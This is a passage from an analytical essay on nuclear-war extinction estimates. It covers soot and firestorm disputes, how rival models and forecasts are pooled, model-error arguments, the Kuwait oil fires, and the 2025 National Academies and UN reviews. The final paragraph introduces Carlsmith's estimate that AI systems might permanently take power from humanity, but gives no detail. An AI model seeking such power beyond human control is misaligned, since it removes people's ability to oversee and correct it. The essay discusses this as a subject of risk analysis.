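On a logarithmic scale, the physical dispute accounts for at most 24 per cent of the gap between Grilo and the superforecasters, and at most 20 per cent of the gap between him and the experts on nuclear risk. The true shares are probably much smaller, because these limits assume that every nuclear detonation in war, even a single one, leads to a global food shortage. The last step accounts for at least a third of the gap with the superforecasters and over 40 per cent of the gap with the experts.

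The forecasters may not have reasoned along Grilo's chain. Some may have been thinking of fallout, engineered diseases or a later collapse, and the table counts any such route in the row for extinction, given a shortage. Those routes depend less on soot, or not at all, so counting them doesn't help the case for soot.

In the passages Grilo quotes, the tournament's forecasters also gave reasons that concern survivors more than smoke. Some argued that people would survive on islands, in caves or in isolated tribes. One noted that Antarctica has about 5,000 inhabitants in summer. Others thought the main danger was a total war that made long-term survival impossible outside well-prepared shelters, but doubted that a collapse could be fast enough to leave fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Ten of 161 participants put the risk at exactly zero. Grilo chose these passages to support a low estimate,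 so they may not represent the participants who gave high ones.

Grilo thinks the tournament greatly overstated the risk. He suspects that people tend to choose probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent for any step they don't understand, and that multiplying a few such probabilities can't produce a very small number. He also points out that there is hardly any evidence on how well anyone forecasts events as rare as extinction. Both criticisms are fair, but the second applies to his own estimate too. His last factor, the chance of extinction after a food shortage, is 1 in a million. With his first two factors and no averaging, it would have to be about 1 in 150 to reach the superforecasters' figure, and no experiment or simulation supports one number over the other.

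The superforecasters' and nuclear risk experts' median extinction estimates for the period to 2050 differ by a factor of 12. That gap is small enough that disagreement about soot could in principle explain all of it, but we can't tell from the medians whether it does.

### Deaths are a different matter

The amount of soot matters much more for estimates of total deaths than for estimates of extinction. In an earlier analysis, Grilo estimated the deaths from climate-related famine after a large nuclear war, defined as at least 1,070 detonations. Giving the Los Alamos and Toon groups equal weight, he expected 22 Tg of soot and 392 million deaths. Expected deaths fall to about 47 million with only the Los Alamos value and rise to about 3.2 billion with only the Toon value. The dispute over soot is therefore worth settling for a government deciding how much food to store, whatever its effect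 on extinction estimates.

Grilo calculates that Rodriguez's results imply about 630 million expected deaths before 2050 from wars between the United States and Russia, while his own analysis gives 12.9 million from all nuclear wars. Soot accounts for only about a tenth of this 49-fold gap on a logarithmic scale, because they expect similar amounts, about 30 Tg for Rodriguez and 22 Tg for Grilo. Rodriguez's estimate of the probability of war is almost three times Grilo's. The largest difference is in the effects of the cooling, since an average war kills most of humanity in her model and less than a twentieth in his.

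Grilo also published a range for each uncertain input to the death toll, expressed as the ratio of a high value to a low one. The ratio is 3.7 for the number of detonations, 4.4 for the size of the warheads, 68 for the soot per kiloton, and 100 for the share of people who starve for a given amount of soot. If all four inputs were high or low together, the death toll could vary by a factor of about 110,000. Grilo treated the inputs as independent, so that extremes partly cancel, and got a factor of 702.

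For independent inputs, the squared logarithms of their ratios add up, and each input's share of the sum is its share of the total uncertainty. The soot per kiloton contributes 42 per cent, the human response to the cooling 49 per cent, and the size of the war and its weapons the remaining 9 per cent. Grilo calls the ratio of 100 for the human response an "out of thin air guess". If it were 10, soot would contribute two-thirds of the uncertainty, and if it were 1,000, about a quarter.

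## How should rival models be combined when any of them may be wrong?

In Grilo's analysis, the results from Los Alamos and Toon's group for soot per kiloton differ by a factor of 68. He and Pinsent both combined the two results into a single probability distribution, bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. This treats the results as imprecise measurements of the same thing. But the groups disagree about what happens when a city burns, and the truth need not lie between their results.

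### One curve or two cases

Pinsent's curve for 100 small bombs runs from 0.0044 Tg at the 5th percentile to 5 Tg at the 95th. It puts 41 per cent of the probability between 0.05 and 0.5 Tg, amounts at least ten times away from either figure. This is the middle ground that Hinge objected to. His alternative amounts to a mixture of two cases, where p is the probability that firestorms form:

expected soot = p × 5 Tg + (1 − p) × 0.0044 Tg

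Pinsent's curve has a mean of 0.7 Tg with its tails cut off, and the mixture has the same mean when p is 14 per cent. Hinge thought this value of p gave too much weight to "no firestorms", since Hiroshima had a firestorm that, in his view, the Los Alamos model can't reproduce. Setting p to 50 per cent would raise the mean to 2.5 Tg.

Pinsent answered that Hiroshima and Nagasaki are too little evidence to rely on, and that the modelling teams may have political agendas. He also suggested that his curve could be read as a guess about how special the conditions for a firestorm have to be. On that reading, the midpoint of 0.15 Tg makes sense, because it corresponds to a war in which 3 of the 100 fires become firestorms, if each firestorm adds 0.05 Tg.

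This defence is stronger than it may look, because cities differ, and some could burn as firestorms while others don't. But the chance of a food shortage depends heavily on whether the doubt is about individual cities or about all of them at once. Suppose a war has 400 detonations over cities, each adding 0.26 Tg of soot if it starts a firestorm, and two analysts both expect 52 Tg in total. One thinks half the fires in any such war would become firestorms, so the soot would always be near 52 Tg and never reach the 84 Tg at which food runs short in Grilo's analysis. The other thinks either all of them would or none would, with even odds, so the war would have a 50% chance of producing 104 Tg and passing that threshold.

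An analyst therefore needs to mix the fire models, to reflect doubt about which is right, and to use a range within each model for the share of cities that would burn fiercely. History hardly narrows that range. If every share from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely beforehand, one firestorm in two cities leaves a 90 per cent interval from 14 to 86 per cent, and that interval is for Japanese cities in 1945. Denkenberger used about even odds.

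The mixture should also include a branch, missing from Hinge's version, for firestorms that leave most of their soot low in the atmosphere, as in the Los Alamos simulation. The later simulations in moist air are a good reason to give that outcome less weight, which a forecaster using a mixture can do by changing one probability. It is hard to say what should change in a single curve stretched between two results.

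### Two ways to average

The same problem returns when two analysts have already reached a final probability. Suppose one puts the risk of extinction at 10⁻⁴ and the other at 10⁻⁹:

- Arithmetic mean: (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁹) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000
- Geometric mean: √(10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 3 million

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the two analysts is right and each is equally likely to be. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a person who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which of two experts to trust. The lower estimate then barely affects the result. If the second analyst said 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹, the mean would still be 1 in 20,000.

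The geometric mean is suited to combining estimates from two people who each have part of the evidence and have already allowed for their own mistakes. In that case, a very low estimate suggests that the person who gave it has evidence the other lacks, so it should lower the combined estimate. If one estimate is 10⁻⁴ and the other is 10⁻¹⁵, the geometric mean is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Jaime Sevilla, who has written about how to pool forecasts, recommends the geometric mean of the odds as a default. (The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they almost equal the probability itself when it is tiny.) One advantage is that the result is the same whether one pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose two experts put an event at 50 and 10 per cent, and both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the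 event will happen as if it won't. They move to 90 and 50 per cent. Pooling their odds gives 75 per cent in either order, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 79 per cent if one pools first and 70 per cent if one pools afterwards.

The geometric mean of the odds also had a slightly lower average squared error than the arithmetic mean on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions (0.116 against 0.122). But this is almost no help with extinction, because squared error can't distinguish a forecast of one in a million from one in a trillion without millions of comparable questions to score.

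The choice of mean can matter even when the numbers are not astronomical. A comment on *Intermediate report on abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* combines three probabilities of 60, 8.96 and 0.0355 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is 23.0 per cent and their geometric mean is 2.67 per cent. The geometric mean is so low mainly because of the lowest estimate, without which it would be 23 per cent.

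An estimate of zero has an even greater effect, because the geometric mean of zero and any other number is zero, however little anyone trusts the model that produced the estimate. With the Los Alamos value for soot, it would take more warheads than exist to cause Grilo's food shortage, so the probability under that model is zero. A mixture that gave Los Alamos 90 per cent of the weight would still leave a tenth of the other group's probability.

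The arithmetic mean is therefore the better way to combine rival fire models, preferably with weights that reflect the evidence. The models make contradictory assumptions about fire and smoke, and a low estimate from one of them isn't evidence of private knowledge.

### The thirty-fourth model

Grilo faced this choice when he fitted statistical curves to the deaths in past wars. Across the 100 best-fitting curves, the median annual risk of extinction was 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The arithmetic mean was 0.13 per cent, about 20 billion times as high.

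Grilo chose the median and defends it in the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction*. The mean of the 33 best-fitting curves is about 10⁻¹³, but the 34th gives 0.0219 per cent a year, and adding it raises the mean by nearly eight orders of magnitude. He thinks no single model should be able to do that, and that the 34th perhaps deserves roughly no weight.

To leave the mean near 10⁻¹³, "roughly no weight" would have to mean a weight below about 1 in 2 billion for the 34th curve. The war record can't justify such confidence, because it contains no war that came close to causing extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, argued that data with so little information about extreme cases should barely change the weights on rival curves. Sevilla also preferred the arithmetic mean here, although his default is the geometric mean. He took the jump as a sign that most of the uncertainty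 is about whether very large wars are much more likely than the other curves imply, and that ruling this out should come first.

Grilo has a good argument against curves that give a high risk of extinction. To reach an annual risk of about 0.012 per cent, a curve has to imply that at least 14.8 per cent of wars that kill a tenth of humanity in a year go on to kill everyone. Grilo finds that share far too high. Stephen Clare, who had earlier estimated the risk at 0.0124 per cent a year, called the share high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and accepted that his estimate might be ten times too large. But even a curve on which 1.4 per cent of such wars end in extinction gives a risk of 1 in 3 million a year, about 5 million times Grilo's median, which is on the order of 10⁻¹⁴.

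Clare also distrusted the median because it was so small, at one extinction in 15 trillion years of wars like those on record. He doubted that the odds had stayed the same since the nineteenth century, given changes in weapons and alliances. Grilo answered that deaths in conflict, as a share of world population, show no clear trend over 600 years. That record is relevant to ordinary wars but is much weaker evidence about a large nuclear war, which has never happened.

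The plain mean isn't believable either. Its risk of 0.13 per cent a year would mean an extinction-level war about every 760 years, and the figure depends on which curves a software library happens to offer. The reasonable answers lie between the two estimates and depend on weights that the data don't determine.

The choice of average also affected Grilo's final figure, which combines the median from past wars with his step-by-step estimate. The arithmetic mean of the two would have been 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or 1 in 3.6 billion, instead of his figure of 1 in 170 billion.

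### Seven papers with one soot estimate

Any average also depends on how many separate opinions go into it. Ord illustrates this with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, dealt to players A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50 per cent chance that C will win. A player holding the king would have said zero, so neither has it. C is therefore certain to win, but averaging the two reports still gives 50 per cent. Combining them correctly requires knowing what each player saw.

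The usual problem in the soot debate is that several studies rely on the same estimate. Wagman's team at Livermore used 5 Tg of soot for consistency with six earlier studies, including the 2007 paper by Toon and colleagues that the figure comes from. Someone who counted papers would find seven in favour of 5 Tg and only the Los Alamos work against it, although there is just one estimate on each side.

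Hinge criticised Pinsent for leaving out the Livermore study by Wagman's team. Grilo also left it out of his soot estimate, because he saw no evidence in it independent of Toon's. Grilo is right about the amount of soot, but Hinge's criticism holds for the soot's height and lifetime, which Wagman's team simulated for itself. So a paper should get a separate weight for each step of the calculation.

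Separate calculations can share a mistake. If two teams both treat smoke as pure soot, or both assume that every detonation starts a mass fire, their agreement is not evidence that the assumption is correct.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

So far the true answer has been somewhere among the models on offer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what happens if it isn't. A scientist who calculates the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument:

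P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from that addition.

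A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and plenty of flawed papers never are. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew about heat from radioactive decay.
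- **Model.** In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb at Los Alamos expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

Grilo's defence of the median seems to contain a slip of the last kind. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, he gives the 33 low curves a highest value of 9.07 × 10⁻¹⁴ and a mean of 1.15 × 10⁻¹³, but a mean cannot exceed the highest value. The slip doesn't weaken his argument, but he missed it even though he is careful and publishes his working.

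*Probing the Improbable* uses particle colliders as its main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times the risk they had calculated.

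The safety case had a gap because it relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence of safety when nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, even lower than the original limit. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't necessarily mean danger. The overall risk depends heavily on P(X | not A), which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

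Physicists made a stronger case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might produce a black hole. They argued that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays and survived. If it could lose its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would long ago have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion is wrong only if all three arguments fail, which is much less likely than one failing if the arguments are independent.

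Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the safety report should not settle the question. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a figure can only be a probability that assumes the physics is right, because no one can be that sure of having made no mistake.

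### What happens to one in 170 billion

The formula is easy to apply to Grilo's estimate of about 6 × 10⁻¹² a year. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Chance that Grilo's argument is unsound | Annual risk of extinction if it is | Overall annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 125 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1 billion |
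| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1 million |

The combined estimate stays close to his own number only in the first row, where the answer would be nearly the same if his argument were wrong. In the other rows, his number contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

The last row comes from a critic, who argued to him that if there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk exceeds 10⁻⁵, the probability to act on is at least 10⁻⁶, even if the risk is practically zero in the other 90 per cent of cases. The critic also asked whether anyone could make 170 billion predictions on subjects this difficult and expect to be wrong only once.

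Grilo replied that this argument proves too much. The human body is also hard to model, yet the chance that someone will grow ten metres tall is astronomically low. He argued that difficulty makes an estimate more uncertain but doesn't by itself make the risk higher, since the true risk could also be any number of orders of magnitude below his figure. He added that his estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction after a food shortage already allows for unknown dangers.

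The point about orders of magnitude does not hold for an average. If the true risk is 10⁻²⁰ instead of 6 × 10⁻¹², the average can fall by at most 6 × 10⁻¹², but if it is 10⁻⁶, the average can rise more than 100,000-fold. Ord and colleagues answer the same objection by noting that practically any other value is higher than an extremely low estimate. For the same reason, doubt should lower estimates that are close to certainty.

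The comparison with height is also weak. Billions of people have been measured, and biologists know roughly why nobody reaches ten metres. Tiny probabilities can be reliable when the mechanism is well understood, as with lottery tickets. But nobody has observed a large nuclear war, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that outcomes with so little precedent are deeply uncertain.

Grilo's allowance for unknown dangers applies only after a global food shortage, so it leaves out any route to extinction that doesn't involve one. Averaging his result with the estimate from past wars also lowered it by a factor of 93, which more than cancels a tenfold or even fiftyfold allowance.

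But the critic's conclusion depends just as heavily on a poorly supported number, the 10 per cent chance that the risk exceeds 10⁻⁵. If that chance were 0.01 per cent, the same reasoning would give only 10⁻⁹. We can compare the chance of a flaw in the argument with error rates elsewhere in science, and 10 per cent or more seems fair for an argument with this many untested steps. We have no comparable record for the risk that would remain if the argument failed. Shulman's fear of released biological weapons and Grilo's confidence in scattered survivors are reasons to choose a higher or lower value, but neither is a measurement.

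Model error also affects some factors in Grilo's chain much more than others. If each factor has a 10 per cent chance of resting on a mistake, his 4.22 per cent chance of a food shortage after a nuclear detonation could rise to 14 per cent at most, even if a mistake there meant that a shortage was certain. But his one-in-a-million chance of extinction after a shortage would rise a hundredfold if a mistake there meant that the chance was only 1 in 1,000.

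## Why have four decades of research not settled the dispute?

Analysts have to weight rival fire models until someone can show that one of them is wrong. Nobody can burn a city as an experiment, so the evidence has to come from wars and accidental fires. Researchers have also spent much less than forty years on the question. Ross recounts that when the Cold War ended, many scientists and policymakers turned to other subjects for nearly two decades. University scientists took up the climate effects of nuclear war again in 2007, and the weapons laboratories followed about ten years later.

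### The Kuwait oil fires

Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq threatened to set fire to all 363 productive oil wells in occupied Kuwait. Sagan, Turco and Crutzen warned that the smoke could do harm far beyond the Gulf. On 22 January, Sagan told television viewers that the effects would be very similar to those of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption led to a "year without a summer". Zimmer (1992) recounted the forecast in *Discover*.

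The Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (30 January 1991) argued that sunlight would warm the soot, which would rise and drift east over South Asia, and that the pall might cover 20 to 40 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. A single night of frost would be enough to destroy the Asian rice crop. The main fear was for the monsoon, which depends on the summer heating of the Tibetan plateau. The article acknowledged uncertainty but considered the danger likely enough that it "should affect the war plans" of both sides.

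Other forecasters disagreed at the time. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a news report in *Science*, the British Meteorological Office and researchers at Livermore expected little effect on global temperatures but possibly strong cooling near the fires. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a Californian think tank, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about 3 km.

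The retreating Iraqi army set fire to 610 wells and other oil installations. In May and June, two research aircraft flew through the smoke. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported that the flights never found smoke above about 6 km, even 1,600 km downwind, while the stratosphere began at about 13 km. Only a tenth of the sunlight got through the thickest parts of the plume, and temperatures in Kuwait were at times about 11°C below normal. But the monsoon did not fail, and the effects on the global climate were probably insignificant.

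The forecast was wrong for several reasons. Some worst-case predictions had assumed about twenty times as much soot as the fires produced. The smoke was paler than expected, partly because brine that came up with the oil added salt to some plumes, so it absorbed less sunlight and rose less. Its particles also took up water readily, although modellers had expected them to repel it, and clouds and rain probably removed them within days. Fire crews put out the last well on 6 November, much sooner than the three years allowed in some early estimates.

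Some who dismissed the danger were wrong about the fires too. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded*, a drilling engineer expected at most 1 to 2 million barrels of oil to burn each day. Hobbs and Radke estimated that 4.6 million burned. The engineer's conclusion was right even though his worst case was less than half their estimate, so the outcome doesn't show that his inputs were correct.

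Turco told Zimmer that the fires gave off less than 1 per cent of the smoke that a full-scale nuclear war would, so comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant". He also complained that television drops all the qualifications and leaves a scientist stuck with one prediction. He compared the episode to the first simulations of ozone destruction, which were wildly inaccurate but correct in their basic principle. Sagan later conceded in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia "was spared".

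Turco was right about the scale. At the 3,400 tonnes of soot a day that Hobbs and Radke measured, eight months of burning would produce about 0.8 Tg, all of it released at low altitude. But he had already scaled his estimates down for Kuwait, and the smoke still rose less high and cleared sooner than forecast. Smoke height and removal are also central to the present dispute, so the failed forecast is a reason to trust that team's judgement on them somewhat less.

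The Kuwait oil fires provide much less evidence about firestorms. Hundreds of separate well fires do not merge into one rising column, and these were too weak to push smoke through the layers of stable air low over the Gulf. The soot measurements are also inconclusive. Nuclear winter calculations assumed that 3 to 10 per cent of burning petroleum turns into soot. Hobbs and Radke found 0.3 to 0.6 per cent in the merged plumes, and 1.6 and 2.8 per cent above two burning pools of oil, which they thought were a better guide to a nuclear war. They concluded that the assumed values might be too high. The later *Deepwater Horizon* measurements, at about 4 and 5 per cent, fall within the assumed range.

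Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose deep into the stratosphere. Each side can now cite a large fire consistent with its models, though neither was a city fire.

### "Nuclear autumn"

In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included winds that spread the smoke, rain that removed some of it and oceans that supplied heat. It produced much milder cooling than the 1983 model, which represented the atmosphere as a single column of air. They judged that the apocalyptic conclusions of the first papers now had a vanishingly low probability. They also wrote that disturbed weather, fallout, ozone loss and the breakdown of basic services could together threaten more people worldwide than the explosions.

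Scientifically, this was an ordinary revision. Sagan himself had expected winds to reduce the cooling, though by less. In public debate, the revised prediction became known as "nuclear autumn", and people who had opposed the theory from the start took it as a retraction. A 1991 opinion piece, now on the Johnston's Archive page *On predictions of nuclear winter from Kuwaiti oil well fires*, cited the revision to argue against Sagan's Kuwait forecast. The piece added that the later studies predicted even this milder effect only for a war in summer, and that the claim about 100 warheads came from an exaggerated special case.

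Ross, by contrast, says the large studies that followed the 1983 papers moderated the most extreme temperature estimates but strengthened the general conclusion that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because crop losses are not proportional to cooling. A July that feels like October is far milder than a nuclear winter, but it could still destroy most of a grain crop. A large reduction in the predicted cooling may therefore have reduced the predicted famine only slightly, which is easy to miss when the result is called an "autumn".

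### Charges of bias

The stakes are high because severe cooling would undermine the case for a first strike, an option some planners want to keep. If smoke from the enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, the attacker could not win a nuclear war even if the enemy never retaliated. Robock and Toon call this argument "self-assured destruction".

Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at Livermore and a supporter of American nuclear superiority, called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to Ross, Teller did not directly contradict the finding of cooling, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know. S. Fred Singer, a physicist who debated Sagan on television about the Kuwait fires, called the hypothesis "politics disguised as science" in comments published by the Independent Institute, and said that its assumptions were contrived to get the desired result.

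Ross makes the opposite charge, that the weapons laboratories would benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture and that their scientists question the objectivity of university researchers without acknowledging this interest. He adds that the laboratories have far more money and computing power than the universities but do not design simulations with them. University researchers learn what the laboratories are doing from conferences and publications.

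Ross's main example is Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, who spoke to the National Academies' committee in September 2023. In reply to a question about how soot settles, Dubey turned to national security, which he said was not his field. He suggested that other countries were less guided by science than the United States, and urged scientists to be "very even handed". Ross takes this as a preference for low estimates. That reads a lot into an improvised answer, since Dubey asked for objectivity, not lower numbers. Ross is more convincing when he disputes the remark about other countries, pointing out that Mikhail Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did.

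Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral and says that criticism of the university researchers is often justified. But he defends them, saying that they state their assumptions and admit what they do not know.

The published results do not fit the charges well. The Livermore team found that sufficiently intense fires would cool the surface, and the Los Alamos team overstated the amount of soot in its own work. On the other side, Toon and Bardeen helped write the wildfire study in which little smoke rose above 12 km. Scientists who simply wanted a particular answer would have had little reason to publish these results.

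A team's interests could still influence which case it simulates, such as an American suburb or the most crowded districts of South Asia. Both teams published their inputs, so outsiders could identify and debate those choices.

### Secrecy and lack of money

Some work on the source term is classified, so outsiders cannot check it as they would published work. The National Academies' committee needed access to secret information for the first phase of its study, when it evaluated computer models of the smoke from nuclear detonations and the resulting fires. Governments also keep their target lists secret, so university researchers have to guess how many warheads would fall on cities.

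Public research on nuclear winter has stayed small. In a lecture abstract published by Stanford's CISAC in October 2026, Toon contrasts the thousands of papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs with "tens" on the possible fate of humanity after a nuclear war. Having so few teams makes it less surprising that so many studies use the same figure of 5 Tg of soot.

### The National Academies study of 2025

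The US Congress asked for an independent review in its defence authorisation act for the fiscal year 2021, and the National Academies published the result on 25 June 2025. The task covered effects on the environment, society and the economy from weeks to decades after a war, but excluded radioactive fallout. The committee described four scenarios for future studies to use:

- a large exchange between major nuclear powers, with 2,000 warheads
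- a moderate exchange, with 400
- a war between regional powers, with 150
- a single detonation

These wars are smaller than many in earlier research. Some studies had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, while the committee thought about half was more likely, because a government would keep weapons back to deter other enemies. Scaling the 150 Tg case down from 4,400 warheads to 2,000 gives about 68 Tg, below Grilo's threshold of about 84 Tg for a global food shortage. The figure would be lower still if many of the 2,000 hit military targets away from cities.

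The Academies' report does not include that calculation. The committee ran no models and did not link its four war scenarios to particular outcomes. Ross notes that it also largely avoided judging which existing studies were more credible. Members went slightly further at the launch, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. They said that only the larger scenarios would be likely to put particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and that whether smaller wars would do so depends on the context.

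The National Academies committee considers simulations of the climate system relatively robust. It finds greater uncertainty in fire and emissions, and in the effects on ecosystems and society, where human decisions matter. The committee calls it a paradox that policy most needs answers where uncertainty is largest. Uncertainty also accumulates from one step to the next.

This matches fairly well where the published extinction estimates differ. But the committee declined to rank its many recommendations, so the report would be little help to a funding agency with money for only one.

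### How a model intercomparison isolates a disagreement

The committee's overarching recommendation is a series of model intercomparisons, in which several teams run their own models on identical inputs, so that any difference in the output must come from the models. Climate scientists adopted this method when their early models gave substantially different results.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose team A simulates a war and finds 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere and 1.5°C of cooling. For the same war, team B finds 0.5 Tg and 0.1°C. Their results differ by a factor of 15, and nobody can tell from the temperatures alone how much of that comes from the fires. A coordinator then gives both amounts of soot to both climate models, at the same height, in the same place and on the same date:

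| Prescribed soot | Cooling in A's climate model | Cooling in B's climate model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 1.5°C | 1.0°C |
| 0.5 Tg | 0.15°C | 0.1°C |

Given the same soot input, the climate models differ only by a factor of 1.5. The fire models account for the remaining factor of 10, which is 85 per cent of the disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The next step would be to run both fire models on the same city district, with the same fuel, humidity and wind, for the same number of simulated hours. If they produced similar smoke, the dispute would be about the value of an input, and a survey of buildings could settle it. If their results still differed widely, the uncertainty would be structural, as the Los Alamos runs with very dense fuel suggest it partly is.

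The Academies propose doing this for every step in the chain, from war scenarios through fuel, fire, plumes and climate to crops, food systems and community resilience. Each exercise would set a lower and an upper bound for its output, and modellers at the next step would use a set of cases spanning that range. A crop modeller could then study the effect of a given loss of sunlight before researchers agree on how concrete buildings burn.

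The Los Alamos team did a small part of this when it simulated the other group's 5 Tg of soot in its own study. Cheung and colleagues chose new amounts of soot, which makes their results hard to compare with earlier ones.

Comparing models can show where they disagree but not which is right, since they may all share a mistake. The committee therefore also wants the models tested against observations. The last exercise on its list concerns the resilience of communities. Even if the whole programme were completed, the step from famine to extinction would still be a matter of judgement.

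### The response to the study

Toon welcomes the call for several agencies to fund research, and his abstract mentions measurements that would help. Satellites can now map the type and volume of buildings worldwide, which would improve estimates of fuel. Instruments could sample the smoke from burning buildings, and aircraft data on wildfires could show how smoke rises. But he writes that by October 2026 no federal agency had set up a research programme, as none had in the previous 40 years.

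Los Alamos and Livermore do not appear to have published their own response. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for both laboratories, presented the study jointly with the Academies. Several of the study's recommendations give the NNSA a leading role in the research, including choosing war scenarios and mapping urban fuel.

Critics of the weapons laboratories dislike that arrangement most. *Nuclear Winter Update*, an online commentary by Schiff, praises the proposed intercomparisons but objects that the nuclear weapons establishment would estimate the smoke from its own secret assumptions about targets. Schiff cites a saying attributed to the physicist Freeman Dyson, that "secrecy hides failure and exaggerates success". He also faults the committee for never acknowledging that a war fought with today's arsenals might cause a climate catastrophe, and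 for ignoring a parallel study at the United Nations.

Schiff's worry about secrecy is reasonable, but an intercomparison could partly address it. The NNSA could publish the smoke amounts and heights used in the climate models without revealing the targets. Outside teams could then test the climate effects of that smoke, though they would still have to trust the NNSA's figures for the smoke itself.

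### The United Nations panel

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly set up a Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which Ireland and New Zealand had proposed. The last UN study of the subject dates from 1988. In the committee vote, 144 states voted for the proposal and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, according to OHS Career's *UN seeks nuclear update*. China was the only nuclear-armed state to support it, and the United States abstained.

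The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in fields from nuclear physics to veterinary science. Schiff counts four from the United States, two from Britain, one from China and none from any other nuclear-armed state. Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, chairs the panel. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, Cetto (2025) told diplomats that one working group studies the physical effects of explosions, including fires and climate, another studies direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and a third studies economic and social consequences. The panel may commission studies as well as review them, and unlike the Academies, it also covers radiation.

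The panel, too, faces suspicions of bias. At its first meeting, in September 2025, panel member Masao Tomonaga, a physician who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, said he hoped the panel would influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as The Japan Times reported. He stated a conclusion before the panel had assessed the evidence, and no published climate or famine model supports that conclusion. But Tomonaga is one of 21 members, and the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, requires objectivity, freedom from political influence and scientific peer review. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's head of disarmament, said in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* that the panel did not aim to be alarmist.

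The panel was still working in late 2026. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026), an events page from the UN's disarmament office, lists sessions in Geneva that September. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published on 3 November by an international association of scientists, describes the assessment as continuing. The final report will go to the General Assembly in 2027. The panel therefore has time to compare existing models using the same inputs, but hardly enough to survey the fuel in dozens of cities or to build and test a new fire model.

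## Which premises drive estimates of AI catastrophe?

Like the nuclear estimates, estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence often use a chain of steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. No climate model informs these probabilities, so they are all judgements. The best-known example comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it no longer controls.

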